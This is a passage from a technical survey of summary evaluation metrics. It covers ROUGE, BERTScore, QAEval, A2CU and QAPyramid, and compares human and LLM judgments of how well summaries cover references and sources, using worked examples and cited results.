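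Goyal and colleagues conclude that metrics like ROUGE can't reliably measure the quality of summaries from prompted models. That follows fairly directly from their results, although the votes and the ROUGE scores come from different articles. The claim that ROUGE fails to measure coverage goes further. It requires that people preferred GPT-3's summaries because they covered more of the reference's content.

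The study wasn't designed to show the first of these. It deliberately left "quality" undefined and asked people which summary they would like to see while browsing the web. In their written reasons, people often marked BRIO down on the BBC articles for misleading or incorrect statements, a problem of accuracy. On the CNN articles, they criticized T0 for being short, including irrelevant details and missing key points, which does concern coverage of the source. But the main comparison there was between GPT-3 and BRIO. The researchers' impression was that GPT-3's summaries contained about as much information as BRIO's, in slightly more words, and were easier to read.

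The vote can't show the second at all, because the voters never saw a reference.

Training better explains the ROUGE gap. BRIO had learned from many CNN/DailyMail highlights how to phrase a summary and which facts such highlights tend to include. GPT-3 had only a one-line request for three sentences. T0's scores support this. T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE-1 for CNN, DailyMail and XSum, which were all in its training data, but lower on Newsroom, which wasn't (25.6 to 27.4).

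Some of BRIO's advantage must come from wording, since ROUGE gives little credit for paraphrase. The rest could come from differences in which facts the summaries contain. ROUGE scores alone can't separate the two, but people can by checking the summaries for individual facts.

### The same summaries judged with and without the reference

For the RoSE benchmark, Liu and colleagues collected four kinds of human judgment on summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. For the ACU score, people checked each summary for the reference's facts. People also rated the summaries from 1 to 5 under three sets of instructions. Under the first, they compared the summary with the reference. Under the second, they read the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. Under the third, they saw only the summary, so those ratings mostly reflect general taste.

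The systems included the three that Goyal and colleagues tested. The table shows the RoSE results next to the ROUGE-1 scores from their CNN sample.

| System | ROUGE-1 F1 | ACU score | Compared with reference | Compared with article | Neither shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 38.5 | 0.43 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| T0 | 35.1 | 0.30 | 2.84 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| GPT-3 | 31.9 | 0.27 | 2.74 | 3.76 | 3.72 |
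| Reference | – | – | – | 2.94 | 2.85 |

ROUGE-1 ranks the systems in the same order as both judgments that use the reference. The ACU score is the more informative of the two because it doesn't depend on wording. GPT-3 stated fewer of the reference's facts than BRIO did, so paraphrase can't fully explain GPT-3's low ROUGE score.

When people compared the summaries with the article instead, they rated GPT-3's highest and the reference lowest. A low ROUGE score can therefore correctly indicate that a summary covers little of the reference, even when the summary covers the source well. In this small test, ROUGE works as a measure of reference coverage but not of source coverage, assuming the ratings in the fifth column measure source coverage.

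There are good reasons to doubt that human ratings measure how much of an article a summary covers. Liu and colleagues collected ratings for 12 fine-tuned systems, not including GPT-3. Across the systems' average scores, ratings made with the article had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with ratings made without it. Nobody can tell from a summary alone what it has left out, so most of what separated the systems must have been something visible in the summary itself. Length is a strong candidate, since it had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings made with the article.

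Individual raters showed the same pattern. In a small check of four raters, a person's rating of a summary when they had the article correlated at 0.40 with their own rating without it, but at only 0.19 with other people's ratings of the same summary with the article. Agreement was also much lower than for fact checking, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 compared with about 0.75.

So the evidence that GPT-3 covered less of the reference is much stronger than the evidence that it covered more of the source. It may have covered more of the source, but people may also have rated its summaries highly because they liked the writing.

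The often-repeated finding that judgments with and without the reference are unrelated also comes from the comparison across the 12 systems. Ratings of how well a summary covered the article had a correlation of −0.25 with ratings of its similarity to the reference, and −0.09 with the length-adjusted ACU score. With only 12 systems, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. That range still rules out the close agreement we would expect if the reference were a good substitute for the source.

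ROUGE scores reflect similarity to the reference here too. Across these systems, ROUGE-1 F1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of similarity to the reference and −0.21 with ratings of how well the summary covered the article. Whether ROUGE does well or badly in a test can therefore depend on which of the two the judges are asked to rate.

### Better references

If the references are the problem, better ones should help. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid six freelance writers $4 an article to write summaries of about 50 words in the style of a newsletter. Crowd workers rated these summaries 4.26 for relevance, compared with 3.45 for the original references and 4.40 for summaries by the instruction-tuned GPT-3.

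The researchers then recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum articles with the freelancers' summaries as references. With the original references, systems that scored higher on ROUGE-L tended to be less faithful to the article, but with the new ones, higher-scoring systems tended to be more faithful. Changing only the references had a large effect, but the test covered only faithfulness and only 50 articles, so it doesn't show how much ROUGE improves as a measure of coverage when the references are better.

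The original references also had some value. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the workers' relevance ratings, which means it ordered about 86 percent of system pairs as the workers did. Relevance is close to source coverage, so this looks much better than the RoSE result, probably because the systems differed far more. Their relevance ratings ran from 1.84, for a tiny GPT-3 model that could barely follow the instruction, to 4.60. ROUGE-L still scored fine-tuned models too high relative to LLMs. Among LLMs alone, a ROUGE-L lead of more than 5 points usually went with better human ratings.

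A good reference is only one of many possible good summaries. The researchers had annotators compare the freelancers' summaries with GPT-3's, which were about the same length, and say which contained more facts. They chose the freelancers' summaries 51 percent of the time, a tie. But the styles differed greatly: on average, GPT-3 copied runs of 12 words from the article, while the freelancers copied runs of two. If a freelancer's summary were the reference, GPT-3 would lose ROUGE points for its wording and for any difference in its choice of facts, even though its summary contained about as many.

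Dropping the reference and measuring word overlap with the source instead wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reward copying. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared one-sentence-style summaries of scientific papers, written by experts and by LLMs such as Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, with the papers' abstracts. The experts' summaries had the lowest overlap because people reworded more.

### What LLMs choose to include

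LLMs are consistent in which facts they choose, so their departures from the reference don't average out over many articles, as random ones would. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 13 models to summarize the same medical trial abstracts, sections of research papers, and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers assumed that a model drops the least important information first, so the shortest summaries contain what it treats as most important.

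One study listed questions that the kind of text being summarized usually answers, such as what treatment a trial tested, and measured how fully each LLM summary answered them. The content that a model's summaries covered most fully hardly changed from one run to the next, and it was mostly similar across models from different companies.

Those choices matched experts' views only weakly. Eighteen experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer each question, and their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.24 with the models' behaviour. The experts didn't agree very well with each other either, with correlations ranging from 0.16 for astrophysics to 0.60 for meetings, so no model could have matched all of them closely. They were also rating questions in general, and people don't always follow their stated priorities when they write summaries.

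Some of the mismatches are still worrying. All three physicians gave a trial's significant statistical results the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries implied a priority of 2.5 on the same scale. If a physician had written the reference, a low ROUGE score for leaving out those results would correctly indicate that the summary had missed important content in the source, as well as content in the reference.

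### Results with newer models

GPT-3 is long out of date, and newer studies disagree on whether LLMs now cover sources better than the people who write references. In *References Matter*, three graduate students rated human and LLM summaries of GUMSum documents without knowing which were which. Relevance scores were similar: the human summaries averaged 4.22 out of 5, and the four LLMs ranged from 4.07 to 4.26. GUMSum's human references were written to careful guidelines, unlike the highlights in CNN/DailyMail.

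More recent models did worse against human summaries in a larger comparison. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five datasets, which include Chinese fiction, science news, recorded talks and European Union law. Crowd workers ranked a human reference and the five machine summaries without knowing their origin. The human summary beat each model in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons.

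On a five-point scale, people rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than GPT's and Claude's for informativeness and faithfulness, but lower for coherence. When the researchers commissioned new human summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

In RoSE, people rated GPT-3's summaries above the human references. This study found the opposite, but its sources are longer and more specialized than CNN articles and its references are better than website highlights, so the difference doesn't show that LLMs have got worse. The study also didn't test whether the same summaries would have won on ROUGE.

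Two studies that used LLMs as judges got conflicting results on whether human or machine summaries are better. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, mostly with small open-weight models, the judges rarely chose the human summary. For most judges, the preference for machine text was strongest when it overlapped little with the human summary. The five models in the 2026 comparison also served as judges, none scoring its own summaries, and they preferred the human summary 70 to 95 percent of the time. The studies used different judges and different references, and either difference could explain the conflict.

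The meaning of a ROUGE score depends more on the quality of the references than on the age of the model. A low score against a CNN highlight may mean only that the LLM's summary gave more useful information than the highlight did. If people rate the references as more informative than the LLM's summaries, a low score is more likely to mean that the summary left out something important, though it may still have said the same thing in other words.

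## What BERTScore adds and what it shares with ROUGE

A reader can't tell from a low ROUGE score whether a summary left something out or said it in other words, so many researchers also report BERTScore. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing but shares only one of the four words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" gets 0.5, even though it is about travel. BERTScore also matches words, but by similarity instead of spelling.

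### From vectors to a score

BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT, which learned to predict hidden words from the words around them, to produce a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Unlike the older word-vector version of ROUGE, which gave each word one fixed vector, BERTScore uses vectors that depend on the surrounding text. For example, "appeal" gets different vectors in a story about a court and a story about a charity.

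The software then compares every token in the reference with every token in the candidate, using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each reference token keeps only its highest similarity, and the average of these is recall. Precision works the same way from the candidate's side:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s_{ij}\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,s_{ij}$$

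Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the candidate, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$. As with ROUGE, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The table applies this to the court example, where the reference is "the court rejected the appeal" and candidate A is "judges turned down the challenge". The similarities are invented for illustration. Bold marks the best match for each reference word.

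| Reference word | judges | turned | down | the | challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.80** | 0.30 |
| court | **0.75** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| rejected | 0.35 | **0.70** | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| the | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.90** | 0.35 |
| appeal | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | **0.75** |

The best matches in the rows add up to 3.90, so recall is 3.90/5, or 0.78. The best matches in the columns add up to 3.75, so precision is 0.75 and F1 is 0.76. The same candidate scored 0.2 on ROUGE-1. Both instances of "the" in the reference match the candidate's only "the", whereas ROUGE would count just one match because it caps repeated matches.

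Candidate B, "the court granted the appeal", reports the opposite outcome. Suppose its four shared words each have a similarity of 0.95 (slightly below 1 because the sentences differ) and "granted" has a similarity of 0.80 to "rejected". Recall, precision and F1 are then all 0.92, so the false candidate still scores higher than the accurate one. B's recall would fall below A's only if the similarity between "granted" and "rejected" were under 0.10, which is unlikely because both words appear in the same kinds of sentence.

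### Model, word weights and the crowded scale

BERTScore is a family of scores, because any model of this type can supply the vectors. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve models and recommend RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, for English. It is also the public BERTScore library's default for English text, according to *WorkflowPerturb* (2026), a paper on testing metrics. The model has 24 layers, and BERTScore uses the vectors from layer 17. Zhang and colleagues chose that layer because it agreed best with people's ratings of translations, so the usual settings were never tuned for coverage in summaries.

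An optional setting gives rare words more weight. It uses inverse document frequency (idf), which for a token $w$ is

$$\text{idf}(w)=-\log\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{\text{number of references}}$$

A token that appears in every reference gets a weight of 0, or close to it after a small adjustment for unknown words. Weighting helped on image captions, but on translations it helped slightly or not at all, so Zhang and colleagues left it off in most of their tests. For measuring coverage, it would usefully reduce the influence of words like "the" and "of". But "not" is also a common word, so weighting would make the penalty for a missing negation even smaller.

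BERTScore's scale is confusing because cosines can run from −1 to 1, but raw scores sit in a narrow band near the top. Scores cluster there partly because vectors from these models tend to point in broadly similar directions, whatever the words mean. The formula also takes each reference word's highest similarity to any candidate word, so every reference word gets a match, even if the candidate is about football and the reference is about a water plant.

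To make scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences for each model and language and averaged the scores of these unrelated pairs. Rescaling uses that average, $b$, as the new zero:

$$\hat R=\frac{R-b}{1-b}$$

For one German-to-English translation system, they report an F1 of 0.943 before rescaling and 0.664 after, which implies that $b$ is about 0.83. Two English sentences with nothing in common therefore score about 0.83 with this model. A raw score of 0.90, which looks like 90 percent coverage, becomes 0.41 after rescaling.

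Rescaling doesn't change which candidate scores higher or turn the score into a percentage of content. Suppose a candidate omits a fact that takes up 20 of the reference's 100 tokens. Suppose also that those tokens would have had an average similarity of 0.95 with the fact included, and that their best matches elsewhere in the candidate average 0.85. BERTScore recall then falls by only $20\times0.10/100=0.02$, or 0.12 after rescaling. The same omission could lower ROUGE recall by as much as 0.20.

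### Synonyms and rewording

BERTScore catches many of the matches that ROUGE misses. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by their similarity to a reference, separately by human score, BERTScore and BLEU, a word-matching score for translation that is similar to ROUGE. One translation had "Hungarian view" where the reference had "opinion in Hungary". It ranked 23rd by human score, 96th by BERTScore and 465th by BLEU.

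BERTScore can still rank loose paraphrases too low. The reference "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play" and the candidate "In fact, several variables play a role" mean the same thing. People ranked that pair 30th, while BERTScore ranked it 446th. BERTScore can also rank errors too high. People ranked a translation with "English" in place of the reference's "German language" third from last, but BERTScore ranked it 131st.

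Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested the metric on examples with two correct translations and one or two wrong ones. They used one correct translation as the reference and checked whether the other scored higher than the wrong ones. It did in 75.5 percent of cases with BERTScore and 36.2 percent with BLEU, about what guessing would give. BERTScore did best when the error was an obviously wrong content word. Its accuracy was 42.9 percent when the error was in a small grammatical word, although some categories had only a handful of examples.

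Their second test is closer to the problem with summaries. Each item had a faulty machine translation, a corrected version of it, and an independent human translation. With the human translation as the reference, BERTScore rated the corrected version above the faulty one at least 97 percent of the time for every type of error. They also used the corrected version as the reference and compared the faulty translation, which shared most of its wording, with the human translation, which was a correct paraphrase. BERTScore rated the paraphrase higher only 44 to 50 percent of the time, except where the faulty version had left a word untranslated (73 percent). BLEU did so less than 13 percent of the time.

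This is the same comparison as between the false Mars summary and the accurate paraphrase of the Apollo 11 reference. BERTScore is much more likely than word matching to score the paraphrase higher, but if these translations are a guide, it will still score the near-copy with the error higher about half the time.

### Negation, numbers and swapped roles

As with ROUGE, an error that changes one word can lower BERTScore only slightly. With a 50-word reference, the score drops by 1/50 of the difference between a perfect match and the wrong word's similarity to the correct one, plus any effect from changes in the surrounding words' vectors.

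That effect can be very small when the error involves negation. *SITAR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, deleted one "not" from transcripts. In one request, the deletion reversed the speaker's choice of flight, but BERTScore F1 was still 0.967. Based on the error rate, one word in 19 was missing, so ROUGE-1 F1 would also be about 0.97. Deleting a different "not" reversed only the reason for the choice, and BERTScore was higher (0.987), as it should be. But in a similar pair about a meeting, the more serious error got the higher score.

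Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, ran a larger test on translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. They kept the translation fixed and damaged the reference, so a good metric should have given a lower score. Reversing a negation lowered BERTScore in about 95 percent of cases, but only by 0.011 on average. Typos that left the meaning intact lowered it by 0.094. The typos had a larger effect because they affected far more of the text, and the size of the drop depends mainly on how much text changed.

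The same study reports that swapping names in the reference raised BERTScore 95 percent of the time. This may result from how the researchers built the test items rather than from a weakness in BERTScore. A simpler metric that counts shared character sequences rose by 43 points out of 100 on the same items, and changing a few names could hardly do that unless the translations already contained the new names.

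The problem with negation also appears in longer texts. *MedMeta* (2026) had language models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, from either the correct evidence or a version with the findings negated. Average BERTScores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with correct evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with negated evidence. Four of the six model set-ups scored slightly higher on average with the negated evidence. If the researchers used the default English model without rescaling, all of these scores are close to what random sentences get, so the metric was unlikely to separate them.

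BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *FinNuE* that two sentences, one giving a revenue increase of 2 percent and the other 20 percent, have a BERTScore of 0.97. The tokenizer splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", and the matching step doesn't compare quantities. As a result, "Revenue increased by 4%" scored as more similar to the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964).

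To measure this, they changed the numbers in thousands of financial sentences. Given an original sentence, BERTScore ranked the version with the closest number above the version with the furthest number 92 percent of the time for random changes and 83 percent for rule-based changes, such as adding a zero. When the comparison involved two different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based changes was 48 percent, no better than chance. A version of BERT with extra training on financial text did no better than the standard one.

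The 48 percent figure sounds worse than it is. The test ranks errors by absolute difference, so changing 1,000 to 1,010 counts as a bigger error than changing 2 to 10, and many readers would disagree. The order of wrong numbers also hardly matters for coverage, since a summary with 15,000 homes and one with 50,000 both miss that 12,000 lost their water. The study doesn't compare a wrong number with a harmless synonym, which would be more relevant.

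BERTScore is clearly better than ROUGE at detecting swapped roles. Zhang and colleagues tested both on a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words. Some pairs are true paraphrases, but others, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", are not. They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. ROUGE-L got 0.536 and BERTScore F1 got 0.685. A BERT model trained on examples of this kind reached 0.831, so the model can learn to tell the sentences apart, but BERTScore's word-by-word matching uses only part of that ability.

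### Missing content and length

BERTScore has the same trade-off between recall and precision as ROUGE. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) scored the original CNN/DailyMail highlights, using ten other human summaries of each article as references. They then damaged the highlights and checked whether the average score fell.

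Cutting off the end of a summary removes content, so any coverage score should fall. BERTScore precision and F1 failed this test, as did ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. BERTScore recall passed, but it failed when the researchers replaced the summary with a copy of the source, because a long text offers more possible matches for every reference word.

Readers need summary lengths to interpret BERTScore recall, just as they do for ROUGE. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 as the safest general choice, but in their small test on shortened texts, recall agreed best with people's ratings of how much meaning the texts kept.

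### How much of BERTScore comes from shared information

Deutsch and Roth analyzed the TAC 2008 summaries and found that 25 percent of ROUGE-1 came from phrases stating the same information. The figure for BERTScore was lower.

| | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Average share from phrases with the same information | 25% | 15% |
| Summaries where that share is below 25% | 51% | 83% |
| Share from topic words | 70.6% | 57.9% |
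| Share from stop words | 54.6% | 32.4% |
| Share from a verb matched with its subject, object or both | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Deutsch and Roth conclude that BERTScore, like ROUGE, mostly measures whether two summaries discuss the same topics. Calling BERTScore the worse of the two would be unfair because of how it matches words.

ROUGE's total includes only words that match. BERTScore's total includes every word in the reference, because each one has a best match, however poor. Suppose a reference has 100 words. ROUGE-1 matches 40 of them, and 10 of those matches link phrases with the same information, so the share is 25 percent. BERTScore finds the same 10 and 4 more that the candidate paraphrased, all with a similarity of 1. The other 86 words have best matches of 0.90. The share is then

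$$\frac{14}{14+86\times0.90}=0.15$$

BERTScore matches more of the shared information here, yet informative matches make up a smaller share of its score. That share also depends on where the scale starts. Rescaling subtracts a baseline, here 0.83, from every similarity. For the same summaries and matches, this gives $14\times0.17=2.38$ for the informative matches and $86\times0.07=6.02$ for the rest, which raises the informative share to 28 percent.

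This objection rules out the comparison with ROUGE. It also gives another reason not to read a BERTScore of 0.85 as 85 percent coverage of the reference, since much of the score comes from reference words with no real counterpart in the summary.

### MoverScore and BARTScore

MoverScore, which came out shortly after BERTScore, also uses word vectors that depend on context. But it matches all the words of both texts at once, choosing the matching with the smallest total distance between vectors, so one word can't be the full match for several others. When Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with the same vectors and settings, MoverScore's matching was not consistently better on translations.

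BARTScore uses a language model called BART to compute how probable one text is given the other, rather than matching words. This creates a new risk of bias when BART also wrote the summaries. He et al. built versions of the metric from BART and from another model, T5, and each strongly favoured summaries by systems based on the same model. The bias was weaker when the metric compared the summary with a reference instead of the source. Repeating text also raised BARTScore when it should have lowered it.

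Zmandar and colleagues corrupted summaries of company reports by dropping, swapping or replacing words, then tested whether metrics scored the original above the corrupted copy. BERTScore and BARTScore did so only 60 percent of the time. ROUGE-2 did best on the swapped and replaced words. The researchers conclude that ROUGE suits extractive summaries and model-based metrics suit abstractive ones. That fits how the metrics work, but comparing originals with corrupted copies doesn't test it directly.

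### When a second score helps

Rudd and colleagues advise tracking several metrics because no single one is enough, and *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) also recommends complementary evaluations. Using several metrics helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all score summaries too high, they may agree with each other, but averaging them won't correct the error.

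The TAC 2008 figures give a rough idea of how different the mistakes are. Across individual summaries, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore each had a correlation of 0.59 with pyramid scores, and Deutsch and Roth report a correlation of 0.74 between the two metrics. If the metrics had nothing in common except the content that pyramid scores measure, their correlation would be only $0.59\times0.59=0.35$. Putting both on the same scale and averaging them would give a correlation with pyramid scores of about

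$$0.59\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+0.74}}=0.63$$

If the errors had been unrelated, the result would have been 0.72, so on this data adding a second metric brings less than a third of the possible gain. MoverScore would add even less, because its correlation with ROUGE-1 is 0.79. But the 2008 systems mostly copied sentences. LLMs reword much more, so ROUGE and BERTScore scores may differ more often on LLM summaries, and BERTScore may add more.

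Kulkarni and colleagues found that negating Indian-language summaries lowered both BERTScore and ROUGE most in Tamil and Telugu. BERTScore therefore also seems to share ROUGE's error of depending on how a language writes negation.

When researchers report both ROUGE and BERTScore, each score can be high or low, which gives four possible combinations. A score is high or low relative to other candidate summaries of the same sources, since neither scale has a natural cut-off.

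| ROUGE | BERTScore | Likely explanation | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The candidate is close to the reference in wording and subject. | Whether its names, numbers and negations are right |
| Low | High | The candidate may be a paraphrase of the reference. | Whether it states the same facts or different ones about a similar subject |
| High | Low | The shared words appear in different contexts, or the two scores treat length differently. | Whether it states any of the reference's facts |
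| Low | Low | The candidate probably states little of the reference. | Whether it rewords very freely, and whether it covers the source well |

A low ROUGE score with a high BERTScore is the combination people most often cite in defence of an LLM's summary, but they can easily read too much into it. In the Eastfield reference, a pump failure shuts the water plant on Monday and leaves 12,000 homes without water. The candidate "Tuesday's pipe burst closed Westbrook reservoir, cutting supplies to 9,500 households" shares no words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0. But most of its words have a close counterpart in the reference, so it could get a respectable BERTScore with every fact wrong. Someone has to read the summary to tell this case from a good paraphrase, but disagreement between the two scores is useful for choosing which summaries to read first.

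High scores on both ROUGE and BERTScore don't rule out factual errors, because a near-copy of the reference summary scores well even when it contains one. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a factual error into every sentence of human-written summaries of film scripts, changing as few words as possible. ROUGE-L and BERTScore hardly fell, while a score based on checking individual facts dropped sharply.

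## Checking coverage fact by fact with questions and language models

A score that checks individual facts drops for such errors because a wrong fact counts as a full miss, however few words are wrong. The Pyramid and ACU protocols need people to list the facts and check for them, which is expensive. For QAPyramid, Zhang and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.20 each to check a candidate for the facts attached to one verb. Three workers did each check, and the average reference had 7.6 verbs, so checking one candidate cost about $4.60. Several research groups have tried to use language models instead.

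### QAEval

Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, introduced QAEval. It takes a reference and a candidate and returns the share of questions about the reference that the candidate answers correctly. There are four steps:

1. Software picks out the noun phrases in the reference, which will serve as answers.
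2. A language model writes a question for each answer.
3. A second model looks for the answer in the candidate, and returns nothing if it decides the candidate has none.
4. The program compares the answer it found with the original noun phrase, either by exact match or by the F1 of their shared words.

The first two steps work well. One of the researchers wrote 801 questions by hand to compare ways of choosing answers. Questions about simple noun phrases covered 91 percent of the content units that pyramid annotators found in the same references, while questions about names alone covered 57 percent. QAEval still misses some details. From "a Turkish novelist was arrested", it generates a question about who was arrested but none about the novelist's nationality.

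Most of QAEval's errors come from its last two steps, answering the questions and checking the answers. On TAC 2008, candidates contained the answer to only 14 percent of the questions, and the answering model identified those questions with an F1 of 52, compared with 92 on the kind of Wikipedia questions used to train it. When the model and a human annotator agreed that an answer existed, the annotator accepted 84 percent of the model's answers, but exact matching accepted only 31 percent. QAEval still checks answers by matching words, the method it was meant to replace, so it can reject correct answers that are worded differently. In one case, the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the model found "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri", which is correct but scores zero or close to it.

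To estimate how much automating both steps hurts the metric, Deutsch and colleagues had people do them instead for a small sample of TAC summaries. The summary-level Pearson correlation with NIST's responsiveness ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.58, close to the Pyramid method's 0.63. With only four systems and ten sets of articles, the differences weren't statistically significant. The automatic version correlates much better with the ratings when scores are averaged by system, probably because each average uses more than 5,000 questions, compared with about 110 for a single summary.

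### The court example again

The reference "the court rejected the appeal" has two noun phrases, so it produces two questions, "Who rejected the appeal?" and "What did the court reject?" In candidate A, "judges turned down the challenge", the answers are "judges" and "the challenge". Candidate B, "the court granted the appeal", contains no answer to either question, because nobody in it rejects anything. The table assumes that the answering model makes no mistakes.

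| Scoring method | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Questions, answers compared by their words | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| Questions, answers compared by meaning | 2/2 | 0/2 |

Comparing answers by meaning ranks the accurate candidate first. ROUGE-1 treats "rejected" as one word in five, but both questions depend on it, so a candidate with the wrong verb gets no credit for either. Comparing answers by their words removes this advantage, since "judges" doesn't match "the court" (the standard procedure ignores "the"). Because B contains nearly all the right words, a real answering model could also reply "the court" to the first question for B, which would put B first again.

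Comparing a summary with a source fact by meaning still requires context. For example, a sentence saying that judges turned down a challenge could be about a court or a cookery show, and only the rest of the summary can show which.

### A2CU and A3CU

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) automated the ACU protocol in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation*. Their A2CU method uses one model to split the reference into short factual statements. A second model, built to detect whether one text implies another, checks each statement against the candidate. The method reports a yes or no for each statement and the proportion marked yes. The court reference would produce one statement, which A implies and B contradicts.

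Both models were trained on the human annotations in RoSE, and the researchers compared the resulting scores with human ACU scores for individual summaries. The table shows the Kendall correlations, including those for a version that checks human-written statements.

| Version | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2CU, statements written by a model | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| A2CU, statements written by people | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
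| A3CU, score predicted in one step | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Human-written statements help on all three datasets, so some of the error comes from the splitting. But even with a perfect list, the scores are far from matching people's, which leaves the checking model with a good deal of the blame. (To see how closely the model's statements resembled the human ones, the researchers used ROUGE-1. The F1 was about 80 to 87.)

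The checker can also learn patterns that don't transfer to other datasets. One variant received both the candidate and the text that the statement came from. Its correlation barely changed on CNN/DailyMail, which supplied its training examples, but fell to 0.20 on XSum.

A3CU predicts the score directly from the two texts, without listing facts first. It was trained on A2CU's scores and then on human ones. It took 2.3 minutes on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 36 for A2CU. The researchers describe A3CU's score as interpretable because it estimates the share of information in common, but a score of 0.4 doesn't show which facts are missing. They also suspect that A3CU is relatively insensitive to small differences between texts, which would explain why it did worse than BERTScore on translations. If they are right, it would tend to miss errors such as a single wrong verb or number.

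### Automating QAPyramid

In QAPyramid, the units are questions and answers about each verb, so listing them takes less judgment. References in Zhang and colleagues' data have 17 of these units on average, compared with 11 ACUs.

In the automatic version, a fine-tuned model, QASem, writes the questions and answers from the reference. GPT-4o, given five worked examples, then checks whether the candidate conveys the information in each question-answer pair, one pair at a time. Its verdicts had an F1 of 85.0 against the majority verdict of three people. An open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 84.9 with a single example, so the method doesn't depend on a commercial model. Human annotators could look at the reference to work out what "it" or "he" meant, but giving GPT-4o the reference made its verdicts worse in an early trial.

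The rule produces no units for a sentence without a verb, and news highlights often leave the verb out, as in "Lewis Hamilton over half-a-second clear of team-mate Nico Rosberg". The researchers wrote questions by hand for about ten summaries that had too few. In other references, two verbs describe the same event, so a candidate that mentions the event gets credit twice.

Across ten systems, the fully automatic score had a summary-level Kendall correlation of 0.55 with the human QAPyramid scores. The correlation was 0.63 when people wrote the questions and GPT-4o only checked the summaries against them. The A2CU results show the same benefit from human-written units, so it seems sensible for people to write the list once for each reference and for a model to check every new system against it.

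### Judges that check a list and judges that give a rating

GPT-4o acts as an LLM judge in QAPyramid, but the term covers very different procedures. In their 2026 comparison of human and machine summaries, Liu and colleagues asked the judge to score informativeness from 1 to 5 by considering whether the summary captures "the key information from the source". The judge has to decide what the key information is, find it in the summary and turn the result into a number, without recording these decisions. The score also concerns coverage of the source, because the prompt contains no list of facts from a reference.

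A judge that checks a list of facts has a narrower task. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) prompts the judge to check whether the summary contains one known claim. *ARC* (2025), which measures how well summaries of long documents cover their arguments, also separates facts that are missing from facts that the summary gets wrong. An Eastfield summary that never mentions the homes without water and one that says there are 15,000 instead of 12,000 both fail to cover that fact, but separate labels identify the second, which would mislead a resident.

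Some prompts give the judge a list of reference statements but ask only for a total. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), the judge counts how many of the statements a set of summaries covers, with half a point for partial coverage. Nobody can check which statements it counted.

The list of facts can also come from documents instead of a human summary. *Beyond Precision* (2026) evaluates long answers against facts extracted from retrieved documents. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4.1 to extract facts from the source and mark each as a main point or a supporting detail. This method can measure source coverage without a reference summary, provided GPT-4.1 identifies the main points correctly.

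Fahimi and colleagues turned to lists because ratings no longer distinguished the models they wanted to choose between. On three public datasets, a judge's overall scores for five models differed by at most about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. But their results for 445 contracts are more favorable to ratings of coverage than their argument is. The table shows four of the eight models they tested.

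| Model | Completeness rating (0 to 1) | Share of the source's listed facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.89 | 0.20 |

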